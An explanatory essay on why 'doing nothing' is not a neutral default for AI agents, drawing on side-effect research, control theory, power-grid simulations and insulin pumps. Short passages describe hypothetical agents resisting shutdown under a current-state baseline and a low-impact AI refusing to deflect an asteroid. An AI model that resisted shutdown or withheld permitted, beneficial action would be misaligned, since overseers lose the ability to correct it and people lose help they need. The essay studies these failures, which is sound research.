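# Why doing nothing is not a neutral default for an AI agent in a changing environment

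## What "doing nothing" and "neutral" can mean

An AI agent is a computer program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, picks an action and observes the result. Examples include programs that play video games, control heating plants or book flights. Every agent is sometimes unsure what to do, and designers often tell it to do nothing in that case. They assume that doing nothing is neutral, meaning that it may not help but won't make things worse. This is more or less true in a world that stays still, but doubtful in one that changes by itself. How doubtful it is depends on what "nothing" and "neutral" mean, and people use both words in several ways.

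The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. Time runs in steps. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. An *action* is a move available to the agent. The current state and action together determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state if chance is involved. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent an action for every state. A *reward* is a number the designer assigns to each step, higher for results the designer wants. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

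### The no-op and the inaction function

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that damage their surroundings on the way to a goal, for instance by walking through a vase. It assumes that the agent can always take a *no-op* action, which has the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. The *inaction policy* takes the no-op at every step. The inaction function, I(s), gives the state that the world reaches from state s if the agent does nothing for one step. Applying it repeatedly gives the state after any number of idle steps, so I(I(s)) is the state after two.

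In a static world, nothing changes when the agent takes the no-op, so I(s) = s for every state s. *Drift* is change that happens while the agent takes the no-op, so I(s) differs from s wherever there is drift.

Suppose a bath holds 200 litres, the tap delivers 10 litres a minute, and a time step is one minute. The state consists of the water level and the position of the tap. From 150 litres with the tap open, one no-op leads to 160 litres with the tap open. Five no-ops fill the bath, and the sixth spills 10 litres onto the floor. With the tap closed, a no-op leaves the state unchanged at any water level, so I(s) = s. Whether the room drifts when the agent does nothing therefore depends on its state.

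When chance plays a part, I(s) is a distribution over possible states, and it is no longer obvious which of them to call "what would have happened". Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, imagine an idle agent in a room where a visitor knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. They want the agent to leave the visitor alone in those cases and not to break the vase in the other 90 per cent. This requires comparing the agent's effects with what this particular visitor was going to do, rather than with an average over all possible visitors. They add that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, where nobody can rerun the same events.

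The other complication is that the no-op does not always mean standing still. It does in the small grid worlds of these papers, where the agent is a marker on a board and the no-op leaves it on its square. But a drone has to work actively to hover, and what it does once the agent is switched off depends on whether a simpler autopilot takes over. Krakovna and her co-authors concede in the 2020 paper that switching off an agent is hard to express as a policy in an environment without a built-in no-op.

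### Three ways of not acting

Taking the no-op *now* settles only one step. An agent that lets the bath run from 150 to 160 litres can still close the tap a minute later, so this single no-op does no harm. Being *off from now on*, by contrast, means following the inaction policy from the present state, and from 150 litres with the tap open, that ends in a flood. An agent can easily carry out the inaction policy without ever choosing it, by deciding afresh every minute that one more minute can do no harm.

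"Doing nothing" can also mean *never having been there at all*. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) define low impact for a powerful AI by comparing the world in which it runs with the world in which nobody ever successfully switched it on. To give the second world a definite probability, they suppose that the start signal passes along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. The AI's impact is then the difference between how one would expect the world to be if the signal got through and if it did not.

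The definition is simple but hard to apply. Armstrong and Levinstein note in a footnote that if the signal failed, the builders would probably try again, so the world without the AI would soon become a world with it. They also distinguish the effects of an AI's decisions from the effects of its existence, since people who know that an AI is running may change their plans whatever it decides. To prevent this, they propose sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is active.

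Suppose a household has an agent that watches the bath, so someone turns on the tap and leaves the room. If the agent is then switched off, the bath overflows. If the household had never bought the agent, someone would have stayed by the tap. "Off from now on" and "never there" therefore lead to different outcomes, even though the agent has not yet done anything. The three definitions agree only where the world is static, the agent has so far changed nothing, and nobody has come to rely on it.

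### Four senses of "neutral"

When someone calls inaction neutral, they may mean any of the following.

- **Unchanged state.** Things stay as they are.
- **Undisturbed course.** The world goes the way it would have gone without the agent.
- **No loss.** Nobody ends up with less of what they value than they have now.
- **No favourite.** The agent leans towards none of its options, and towards none of the rival models of the world that it thinks plausible.

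In a static world, the no-op satisfies the first three senses together. If I(s) = s, the state stays the same. It would also have stayed the same without the agent, so the agent has disturbed nothing. The value people get from the state is unchanged too, because it depends on the state. The only loss comes from delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that comes a step late is worth 0.9. People who work only with static examples have no reason to tell these three senses apart, which may be why "neutral" so often goes undefined.

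Even in a static world, doing nothing is different from having no favourite among actions. Suppose a bath is empty, its tap is closed, and an agent cannot tell whether its owner wants a bath. Leaving the tap closed is right only if the owner does not want one. If the owner does, the agent can still open the tap a minute later with little lost, because the world has not changed in the meantime. A policy with no favourite would instead pick an action at random each time, which has similar results to doing nothing only in some environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that such a policy would hardly affect the world in the building game Minecraft, but that in other environments random actions could change the world radically and do great harm.

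The table applies the four senses to the bath, for an agent that does nothing from 150 litres on.

| Is inaction neutral? | Tap closed, agent has touched nothing | Someone else opened the tap | The agent opened the tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged state | Yes | No | No |
| Undisturbed course | Yes | Yes | Depends on what "without the agent" means |
| No loss | Yes, apart from delay | Only until the water reaches the rim | Only until the water reaches the rim |
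| No favourite | No, but the choice stays open | No, and the choice soon closes | No, and the choice soon closes |

When someone else has opened the tap, the agent cannot keep the whole state as it was. Closing the tap holds the water level but changes the tap's position, while leaving it open lets the water rise. An agent told to "keep things as they are" therefore first needs to know which things to keep. The undisturbed course is clear in this case, because the bath floods if nobody intervenes. For anyone who wants a deep bath, the first five minutes are a gain, and the damage begins in the sixth.

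Now suppose the agent has two models. On the first, the owner is next door and will be back in time, so closing the tap would spoil a bath. On the second, the owner has gone out, so closing the tap would save the floor. If the agent departs from the no-op only when doing so is better on every plausible model (a *unanimity rule*), it will leave the tap running. Here the rule leads to the same action as using only the optimistic first model, even though it looks impartial between the two. After the sixth minute, the agent can no longer reverse that choice.

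If the agent itself opened the tap, the flood, the damage and the choice of whether to close the tap are the same as before, but the undisturbed course of events now depends on how it is defined. The bathroom floods if the agent is switched off from now on, whereas the bath would be empty and the floor dry if the agent had never existed. An agent that stands back at this point and claims it is not interfering is comparing its behaviour with a course of events that it started.

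### A default as a choice and a default as a measuring point

Designers use the no-op in two ways that are easy to confuse. As a *fallback action*, it is what the agent does when its decision rule allows nothing else. As a *baseline*, it is used to estimate what would have happened without the agent's actions, so that the agent's effects can be measured by comparison. Research on side effects uses three baselines: the world as it was at the start, the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since then, and the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

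The people who use the no-op as a baseline do not recommend it as conduct. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues write that their baseline policy represents "what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action". They say a default course can have bad outcomes, but the agent does not cause these, so they do not count among its side effects. The baseline is meant to filter out such outcomes, because an agent penalized for them has a reason to interfere with what other people are doing.

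The same point came up in the comments on Victoria Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). A commenter asked whether an impact measure should also judge the baseline, since what happens by default is sometimes fine and sometimes a death. Krakovna answered that the baseline is meant to show what happens by default, and that specifying what *should* happen usually requires human input for each environment, which this line of research tries to avoid. If someone dies while an agent is not deployed, the death does not count as part of the agent's impact.

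The commenter then proposed comparing every outcome with the current state of the world instead. Alex Turner, another researcher in the field, replied that he liked the idea but that it gives an agent strong reasons to avoid being shut down, because the agent is currently running and being switched off would count as a large change. Keeping the world as it is now is therefore not a safe substitute for letting it develop as it would have without the agent's interference.

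A baseline can attribute effects correctly and still be a bad action to take. Let V(a) be the value of what follows action a. The effect of a, measured from the no-op, is V(a) − V(no-op), so the effect of the no-op itself is always zero, whatever V(no-op) is. Suppose the flood does 500 units of damage, while closing the tap loses 1 unit of value in bathwater. Doing nothing then has an effect of 0, and closing the tap has an effect of +499. If someone else opened the tap, zero is a fair measure of how much of the flood the agent caused, but it doesn't show whether the flood is acceptable.

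Subtracting V(no-op) from the value of every action doesn't change their ranking, so it does no harm if the agent picks the action with the highest result. It does harm when designers penalize any departure from the baseline, good or bad, or when the agent accepts a score of zero. Armstrong and Levinstein give an extreme example in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and people ask an AI with a low-impact requirement to aim the laser that would deflect it. The AI refuses because a saved Earth would be enormously different from the Earth that would have existed without the AI. The baseline correctly excludes the asteroid from the AI's impact, but the low-impact requirement still leads the AI to let the asteroid destroy Earth.

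Their solution uses two AIs, one to compute the laser's horizontal coordinate and one to compute the vertical. Each is designed to consider only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the second coordinate, so each AI can give its correct answer and still count as having low impact. When both are on, the laser has both coordinates and hits the asteroid. The workaround is needed because, as they put it, people want low *negative* impact rather than low impact overall, and nobody can define the negative impacts in advance.

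A defender of baselines can answer that the baseline was never meant to determine the agent's choices alone. In the scheme of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives its task reward minus β times its deviation from the baseline, where β sets how much the penalty counts. With a sensible β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through a vase but not the reward for an omelette that requires broken eggs. Likewise, an agent whose task is to keep the bathroom dry will close the tap despite the penalty. The answer seems right for these cases, but an agent whose task is to fold towels in the same bathroom gets no reward for a dry floor, so the penalty discourages it from touching the tap. Somebody has to decide by other means whether that agent has a duty to save the floor.

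### Keeping things as they are, or keeping out of it

The distinction between an unchanged state and an undisturbed course also comes up in philosophy. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that people who think a safe method of raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall are showing *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the way things are. In their basic test, they ask these people whether lowering intelligence would be good. People who think both changes would be bad need to explain why the present level happens to be the best one.

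The *double reversal test* goes further and makes use of drift. Bostrom and Ord imagine that a chemical which causes mild brain damage has got into the water supply and cannot be removed. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and Bostrom and Ord say people should surely take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to vanish. If people do nothing, their brains will recover, the therapy will still be at work, and they will end up more intelligent than people were at the start. It would be absurd to poison the water to prevent this. But if they accept this rise in intelligence, it is hard to say why it would have been wrong to bring about the same rise with the therapy alone, had there never been any poison.

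Bostrom and Ord explain that the argument combines two ways of seeing the status quo. One is the current value of the thing in question, which people intervene to preserve when they take the therapy. The other is the state that results if nobody intervenes, which people preserve when they let the poison fade. No one could run the test in a static world, because the two would always be the same.

Neither of two simple defaults matches what most people would want in both decisions. An agent that always takes the no-op wrongly lets the poison do its damage, then rightly lets the recovery happen. An agent that always preserves the current level is right to give the therapy, but years later it poisons the water. The no-op default has little to do with status quo bias and looks more like what Bostrom and Ord, in a footnote, call *omission bias*: preferring a harmful outcome that results from an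 omission to a less harmful one that results from an action.

Bostrom and Ord's claim for the test concerns consequences only, and they allow that someone who draws a moral line between acting and allowing may see a relevant difference between the two scenarios. Clarke (2020), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that their characterization of the test needs modification. The test also does not always favour change. Bostrom and Ord think it could be reasonable to resist a shift in average human height in either direction, because clothes, buildings and vehicles fit the heights people have now. If so, the current value is what matters, and an agent that let height drift in either direction would be making a mistake. None of this affects the distinction between the two kinds of status quo, which holds even if the argument about intelligence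 fails.

### Drift towards what people want

So far drift has mostly meant damage, with the filling bath as a partial exception. Marklund and colleagues start from the opposite expectation. To define catastrophic performance for AI agents, they need a point below which an agent does harm. Besides transition probabilities for each action, their model of the world includes a *no-agent transition matrix*, which gives the probabilities of moving from state to state when the agent has not been deployed. This matrix has the same role as I(s), but in a world with chance, and it is not one of the agent's actions. The *baseline value* is the expected total of discounted rewards, according to the designer's true preferences, if the world follows this matrix from the moment the agent becomes available. An agent is beneficial if it achieves more than the baseline value and detrimental if it achieves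 less.

Side-effect research uses the no-agent course as a reference point for measuring and restraining an agent's impact, as Marklund and colleagues point out, but here it is a standard for judging how well the agent did. The agent's result is still compared with that course, not with the present, so an agent that changes nothing while an asteroid arrives scores exactly at the threshold, neither beneficial nor detrimental.

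They expect the baseline value to be fairly high in realistic cases. Past human activity has already improved the world by human lights, and continued human activity may make it drift towards desirable states. (They add a third reason, that human preferences evolved to fit the world: people want oxygen and there is oxygen.)

In a toy example, the world is a grid of 48 by 48 squares, with one spot that people want to reach and one that they want to avoid. The starting square is probably near the good spot, because people have already been at work. Without the agent, the state stays put with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise moves one square closer to the good spot. With a discount factor of 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from how good the starting square is and 3.7 from the movement toward the good spot, so nearly half of the value depends on that movement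 continuing.

Once the agent is in charge of this grid, its own moves determine the state, and one of those moves is "stay". An agent that stayed at every step would hold the world at its starting square and collect about 4.1, well short of 7.8. Under the definition that Marklund and colleagues propose, this agent is detrimental because it stopped an improvement that was under way. "Stay" is not the no-op, despite appearances, because turning the agent off would have let the improvement continue.

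The size of these figures means little, because Marklund and colleagues chose the set-up for convenience and call their choice of distributions quite arbitrary. The sign is more interesting, but they note that the baseline value would be negative if the world started near the bad spot and human activity for some reason tended to make things worse. They call that case contrived, a description that is plausible for human activity as a whole, since people mostly try to improve their surroundings, but much less plausible for a single bathroom with the tap running and the owner out.

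## Drifting plants: how long a system can be left alone

The world can drift towards what people want or away from it. This takes time, so an agent that plans to wait needs to know how much time it has. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer machines and processes, offers a way to calculate this. Engineers call the system they steer a *plant*, whether it is a chemical works, a drone or a heated room.

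### What runs when the input is zero

Many plants fit the equation

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

The state x is a quantity such as temperature, and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. The agent chooses the *control input* u, and g(x) is the strength of that input in state x. The function f(x) is the *drift term*. If the agent sets u to zero, the equation becomes dx/dt = f(x), and the plant follows its own dynamics. The inaction function I(s) from side-effect research gives the state the plant reaches after following f for one time step. With u still at zero, the plant stays in any state where f(x) = 0, which engineers call an *equilibrium*.

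Engineers often measure the input u from a plant's normal settings, so zero input to a valve that is normally 40 per cent open means leaving it 40 per cent open. Cutting the valve's power is a different intervention, because the valve may spring shut and the plant will then drift differently. For an agent that sets valves, the no-op means leaving them where they are, provided they stay there when the agent is switched off.

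The effect of zero input on a plant near an equilibrium depends on the plant. The simplest discrete-time model is x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), where x is the deviation from the desired value, u is the input, and a is a positive number.

- **Stable plant (a below 1).** Deviations fade by themselves. With a = 0.9, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.35 after ten idle steps. A hanging pendulum behaves like this, and doing nothing repairs the error.
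- **Marginal plant (a equal to 1).** A deviation neither fades nor grows, but a steady push adds up. The bath with its tap open gains the same 10 litres every minute.
- **Unstable plant (a above 1).** Deviations feed on themselves. With a = 1.1, a deviation of 1 becomes 2.59 after ten idle steps and 117 after fifty. A broom balanced on a palm behaves like this, falling faster the further it has tipped.

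An unstable plant can look static if it is tested only at exactly x = 0, where the no-op leaves it unchanged. If a = 1.1 and the agent does nothing, a nudge of 0.001 carries the state past 10 in 97 steps, so a test at x = 0 doesn't show that the agent can safely be idle.

### Undamaged and beyond saving

Suppose this plant starts at x = 1, the agent can push by at most 0.5 in either direction per step, and damage begins at 10. If the agent always takes the no-op, the state after t steps is 1.1 to the power t, which is 9.85 at step 24 and 10.83 at step 25. The agent can wait at most 16 steps before it acts, even though damage doesn't begin until step 25. By step 17, x is above 5 and grows by more than 0.5 per step, so the agent can no longer push it back.

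To see why, suppose the agent pushes back as hard as it can, with u = −0.5. In one step the state then changes by

0.1x − 0.5

This is negative if x is below 5, so the agent is winning. At x = 5 the push and the drift cancel exactly. Above 5 the drift adds more than the agent can take away, and the state rises even under full correction. Subtracting 5 from both sides of the plant's equation shows how fast:

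x(t+1) − 5 = 1.1 · (x(t) − 5)

Even under the largest push, any distance above 5 grows by 10 per cent a step, just as the deviation from zero did without control. In general, if the growth factor is a and the largest push is U, the agent can hold the plant at levels up to x = U/(a − 1), which here is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Up to that level the plant is in a *recoverable state*, meaning that some available sequence of actions can still prevent the harm. Left alone, the plant is still recoverable at step 16, when x is 4.59, but not at step 17, when x is 5.05.

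The table gives the outcome for an agent that waits and then corrects with all its strength.

| Agent starts correcting at step | State by then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Back to 0 in 3 steps |
| 10 | 2.59 | Back to 0 in 8 steps |
| 16 | 4.59 | Back to 0 in 27 steps |
| 17 | 5.05 | Passes 10 at step 65 |
| 20 | 6.73 | Passes 10 at step 32 |

If an agent resolves its doubts at step 20, the plant is still undamaged and a third of the way short of the damage level, but the agent can only delay the damage from step 25 to step 32. Waiting before step 17 also made the repair take longer and longer, but the agent could still complete it.

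The bound does not depend on the damage level. If engineers rebuilt this plant to withstand 20 instead of 10, the idle plant would last until step 32, but the agent would still have to act by step 16. A stronger control helps more. If the agent could push by 1 instead of 0.5, the bound would rise to 10 and every undamaged state would be recoverable. Faster drift lowers the bound and brings the plant to it sooner. With growth of 20 per cent a step, the bound falls to 2.5 and the idle plant passes it at step 6, although damage comes only at step 13.

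The bath from the previous section allows much more delay, because closing the tap stops the whole inflow at once and the agent can do this any time before the water reaches the rim. A car left without a driver on a highway may be past saving within seconds. The time to damage is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent can wait, unless the agent's controls are strong compared with the drift.

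### The states that inaction keeps safe and the states that control can keep safe

Two sets of safe states are easy to confuse here. The first contains the states from which the plant stays safe for T steps without control, which in the example are those below 10/1.1^T. The second contains the states from which *some* permitted control keeps the plant safe for T steps, here those below 5 + 5/1.1^T. The second set always includes the first, since zero is a permitted control.

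| Steps T | Safe without control if x is below | Safe with the best control if x is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.21 | 8.10 |
| 10 | 3.86 | 6.93 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 5.74 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 5.04 |
| No limit | 0 | 5 |

In the last row, the agent can also hold the plant at exactly 0 or 5. In viability theory, the mathematics of staying within limits, the set in the bottom right corner is called the *viability kernel*.

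A state can be in the first set for a short T and still be unrecoverable. At step 20 the plant is at 6.73 and would stay undamaged for four more idle steps, so a forecast of what happens if the agent does nothing would show no damage over that period. Conversely, the starting state of 1 fails the uncontrolled test for T = 25 but is recoverable. Before waiting k steps, an agent should check that the plant will still be recoverable afterward, which for this plant means that 1.1^k · x is at most 5.

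For plants with several interacting variables, engineers find the recoverable states by *reachability analysis*. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes the standard method, which starts from the limits at the final time and works backwards until the set of recoverable states stops changing. In the example, the plant is safe at the final time if it is below 10. One step earlier it must be below 9.55, because a plant at 9.55 reaches 10 even with full correction. Going further back, the threshold falls to 9.13, then 8.76, and eventually settles at 5.

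The method also allows for the worst disturbance the designer thinks possible. If outside shocks can add as much as 0.1 per step, the agent has to use part of its push to counter them, and the bound drops from 5 to 4. If the shocks also hit the plant while the agent waits, the plant passes 4 at step 10, so the safe waiting time shrinks from 16 steps to 9.

Fisac and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, built a supervisor for learning robots on this basis. The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that the learning program can act freely until either the safety calculation requires a correction or new observations lower confidence in that calculation. The supervisor then takes over with a control that preserves safety. In the experiment, a small four-rotor drone learned by trial and error without crashing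 and backed away from a strong disturbance.

Under the second condition, the supervisor intervenes more when the drone's model of the world starts to look wrong, whereas an agent that falls back on the no-op intervenes less. The supervisor can do this because it has a safety control ready before any doubts arise. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes a related method, the predictive safety filter, which treats a state as safe only if a sequence of safe inputs, for instance from a backup controller, leads from it back to a region known to be safe.

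Such guarantees depend on the model used to calculate them. The drone's safety analysis treated it as a single point with mass, and *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees* acknowledges that the calculation is generally hard. If nobody has modelled a plant well, the agent is also unsure of the bound.

### A chemical plant and a reactor

The *Tennessee Eastman process* is a simulated chemical plant that turns gases into two liquid products. Engineers have tested controllers on it for over thirty years. *Advantages of OKID-ERA Identification in Control Systems* (2022) describes it as strongly nonlinear and *open-loop unstable*, meaning that deviations grow if nobody adjusts the inputs. All four of its reactions give off heat. The plant also feeds unused material back into the reactor, so its units affect one another more than they would in a simple chain.

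The simulator's hard limits correspond to the 10 in the example. In the version that *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) uses, the plant shuts down automatically if the reactor's pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals above atmospheric, if its temperature reaches 175 °C, or if a vessel becomes too full or too empty. The reactor, for example, has to hold between 2 and 24 cubic metres. Eastman Chemical Company first supplied the simulation without a controller, according to *SensorSCAN* (2022). *SensorSCAN* added one to generate its data, because the process is unstable without it and real plants run with controllers.

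Even a controlled plant can drift out of its limits. In *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017), one of the simulator's hardest standard disturbances began at hour 10. The plant shut down after 17 hours and 43 minutes because the liquid in one vessel, the stripper, ran too low. Controllers were running throughout, so a plant without them could well have failed sooner.

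The same loss of feed does not push the plant past its limits in the 2026 benchmark's test at normal production, which uses a different control arrangement. At maximum production, that arrangement reaches the pressure limit in every episode, but the benchmark's reference solution keeps the plant running. A state can therefore be recoverable even if the installed controller fails from it. It is unrecoverable only if every available sequence of actions fails, which is much harder to establish.

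The chemical plant is safe to leave alone after its automatic shutdown, at least in the simulator, but a nuclear reactor that has just shut down still needs somebody or something to remove its heat. Inserting the control rods ends the chain reaction, but the products of earlier fission keep decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown the core still produces about 6 per cent of its full power, and a day later it can still produce 1 per cent. For a reactor with a full heat output of 1,000 megawatts, that is 60 megawatts at first and 10 megawatts after a day. Even 10 megawatts can boil away about 16 tonnes of water an hour.

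At the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, the earthquake of 11 March 2011 triggered an automatic shutdown of the three reactors that were running. This was the right way to stop the chain reaction, but the fuel still gave off heat that had to be removed. The tsunami that followed stopped the backup diesel generators, so the station lost power, cooling failed, and all three cores melted down. Later computer simulations suggest that damage to the core of Unit 1 began as early as four or five hours after the tsunami, while some of the operator's first estimates put the serious damage well into the next day.

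Unlike the drift in the 1.1 plant, decay heat weakens with time. An operator who keeps the core cool through the first days has an easier task afterwards, and waiting becomes less dangerous. But the heat accumulates if nothing removes it, so the core can still overheat while decay heat is falling. Engineers can also change the drift by building cooling that works without pumps or operators. If that cooling works, inaction is safe, which is often better than relying on an agent to act in time.

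### Power grids, where an idle agent lasts for days

The best figures on how long a do-nothing agent survives come from research on electricity grids, where researchers routinely test one. They use *Grid2Op*, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE, which also launched the *Learning to Run a Power Network* competitions. The simulation advances in five-minute steps as demand and generation change. The agent can switch lines on and off, or reconnect equipment within a substation to reroute power.

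A line's *load* is the power flowing through it as a share of what it can carry without overheating. If the load stays above 100 per cent for more than a few steps, the simulator disconnects the line, and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload. The episode ends when a consumer or generator is cut off.

The do-nothing agent leaves every switch as it is, but the simulator still manages voltage and balances generation with demand (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Those are two of an operator's three main duties, so the idle agent survives only the drift that remains after other controllers have acted.

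The table compares results on a small grid with 14 substations. Episodes lasted three weeks in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026), and four weeks in *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) and in the study by Van der Sar and her colleagues. PPO and DQN are two widely used learning methods. A *greedy* agent simulates each action and takes the one that gives the lowest maximum load at the next step.

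| Test | Share of the episode that the do-nothing agent survives | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| van der Sar and colleagues | 20.9% | PPO 87.3%, greedy 100% |
| van der Sar and colleagues, with attacks on lines | 1.9% | PPO 5.7%, greedy 9.0% |
| Dmitruka and Freivalds | 26.2% | PPO 64.2%, decision tree 78.2% |
| Zetto and colleagues | 10.5% | DQN 1.1%, improved PPO 91.8%, planning agent 98.4% |

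In the newest test, from August 2026, the idle agent lasts 847 steps, or about three days, and the best agent lasts 7,937 steps, almost the full four weeks. The best agent is modelled on the chess program AlphaZero and searches through possible sequences of switching actions before choosing one. The DQN agent lasts only 89 steps, under seven and a half hours, so a badly trained agent can be far worse than doing nothing. The idle agent's survival time differs by a factor of two between the two tests with four-week episodes, so it is best compared only with other agents in the same test.

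Results varied widely between episodes. Out of 100 episodes in Dmitruka and Freivalds's test, the do-nothing agent got through the first week in 26 and all three weeks in 3. Their decision tree, a compact set of rules distilled from a PPO agent, completed all three weeks in 59. In one episode, the do-nothing agent's grid collapsed around step 500 after a single overloaded line set off a cascade, while the tree kept the grid running until about step 4,800. In another, every agent failed at about the same time, so either the grid could not be saved or none of the agents had the right actions.

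A power grid can be left alone for less time if it is larger or if accidents occur. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports that on the much larger grid of the 2022 competition, the do-nothing agent survived a median of 229 steps, about 19 hours, compared with 1,232 for an agent that changes the grid's layout. The competition gives the do-nothing agent a score of zero by definition, but as in side-effect research, this zero is only a reference point, since doing nothing ends in a blackout.

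### Why grid agents do well to wait while loads are low

The agents that beat the do-nothing agent also do nothing much of the time. Since the first competition in 2019, designers have usually given them an *activation threshold*: as long as every line's load is below it, the agent takes the no-op. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, write the rule as

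action = the learned policy's choice, if the highest line load ≥ δ; otherwise the no-op

where δ is the threshold. The planning agent of Zetto and colleagues likewise starts its search only once the highest load has passed a threshold, 98 per cent in their standard settings.

Forced idleness can improve an agent enormously. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, made their agents idle whenever the loads were below 95 per cent. On the small grid, the share of a month that the DQN agent survived rose from 0.07 to 0.86, and the PPO agent's from 0.74 to 0.99. (On the larger grids they tested, no agent reached 0.3 with or without the rule.)

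Van der Sar and colleagues took trained agents and varied the threshold, the load at which they start to act. PPO agents trained with a threshold of 95 per cent survived 96 per cent of the time steps when they acted only at loads of 99 per cent or more. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the same agents survived 19 per cent of the time steps, slightly less than the agent that never acts.

A grid with low loads can absorb ordinary changes in demand, so it can be left alone for a while and still be recoverable. Most switching actions on such a grid can do much more harm than good. Dogoulis and Cordy's random agent lasts an average of 1.6 steps, or eight minutes. An action can also limit what the agent does next, because a substation or line needs a cooling-off period before the agent can change it again. And an agent with a threshold doesn't have to learn when to do nothing, so its training concentrates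 on the dangerous moments.

This is good evidence for inaction as a default, but only while the grid is far from its limits. That is when the grid agents wait, regardless of how sure they are about what to do. An agent that waits because its models disagree would also wait at a load of 99 per cent, where these agents start to act. Van der Sar and colleagues expect that a threshold much above 100 per cent would make things worse, since lines would break before the agent intervened.

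Some designers make the test look ahead by simulating one step of doing nothing and activating the agent if the resulting load is too high. This checks only whether the system stays within the threshold for one more step without control. The plant with growth of 10 per cent would pass the equivalent check at step 20, because the next idle step takes it from 6.73 to 7.40. That is well below 10 but already too high for the agent to bring back down. The check works better on a grid because a single switching action can relieve an overloaded line at once, and the simulator allows a few steps of overload before it disconnects the line.

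## Medical courses: untreated illness and treatment already under way

On a power grid, it is fairly clear what doing nothing means. With a patient it is less clear, because treatment is often already running when an agent becomes unsure. Suppose a computer controls the pump that gives someone insulin. If its instructions tell it to do nothing when in doubt, it could

- give no insulin for now, but keep measuring,
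- leave the current dose running,
- return to a dose that somebody programmed in advance, or
- shut the whole device down.

Before treatment begins, a patient has no current dose and no device, so all four amount to giving no drug. Once treatment is under way, the four can have opposite effects.

### When an insulin pump loses its sensor

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take up sugar (glucose) from the blood. Too much insulin makes glucose drop, and severe *hypoglycaemia* can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. With too little, glucose rises and the body burns fat instead, releasing acids into the blood and causing *diabetic ketoacidosis*, which can also kill. An automated insulin system combines a glucose sensor under the skin, an algorithm that keeps recalculating the dose, and a pump. The pump stores a *basal rate*, a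 background dose it can deliver without the algorithm.

According to *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, the greatest short-term danger is hypoglycaemia, largely from too much insulin or from exercise, while high glucose is a longer-term risk. But if the pump stops delivering insulin, high glucose can become dangerous within hours, because the pump's rapid-acting insulin soon wears off and the patient usually has no slow-acting insulin in reserve. A short stop does little harm, but one that lasts all night can put the patient in hospital. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* says users should be able to stop glucose control safely for at least 15 minutes, for instance to replace a sensor or an insulin cartridge.

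An example with invented but realistic numbers shows how much the options differ. An adult uses about 50 units of insulin a day and has a basal rate of 1 unit an hour. One extra unit eventually lowers this person's glucose by about 2 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and the target range is roughly 4 to 10 mmol/L. After a large meal, the algorithm raises the rate to 3 units an hour. Then the sensor fails, and nobody notices for three hours.

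| What the pump does for three hours | Insulin delivered | Eventual glucose compared with the basal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers nothing, or shuts down | 0 units | About 6 mmol/L higher |
| Returns to the basal rate | 3 units | Same |
| Keeps the last rate running | 9 units | About 12 mmol/L lower |

If the basal rate would have held glucose at 10, continuing the last rate leads to severe hypoglycaemia well before all of that insulin has taken effect. If the sensor instead fails while the algorithm has paused delivery because glucose was falling, keeping the current dose means giving no insulin, perhaps until morning. The dose changes every few minutes in response to current glucose, so an agent that freezes it keeps responding to an earlier level.

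Manufacturers and doctors have mostly settled on the preset dose. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* reports that all existing closed-loop systems revert to the preset basal rate if they fail. The trial protocol *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* has the pump start its preset delivery within 30 minutes of losing sensor readings, which limits both under- and overdelivery. In the example, 30 minutes at the high rate would give the patient only 1 unit too many, enough to lower glucose by 2 mmol/L. A similar protocol for children and adolescents, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, applies the same rule when the smartphone that runs the algorithm stops working or goes out of range.

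These protocols do use zero insulin as a fallback in one situation. If the algorithm loses contact with the pump but the sensor still works, the pump itself suspends delivery when glucose is low and resumes it later. The sensor readings still show whether the patient needs insulin, and the pause lasts only as long as it is needed.

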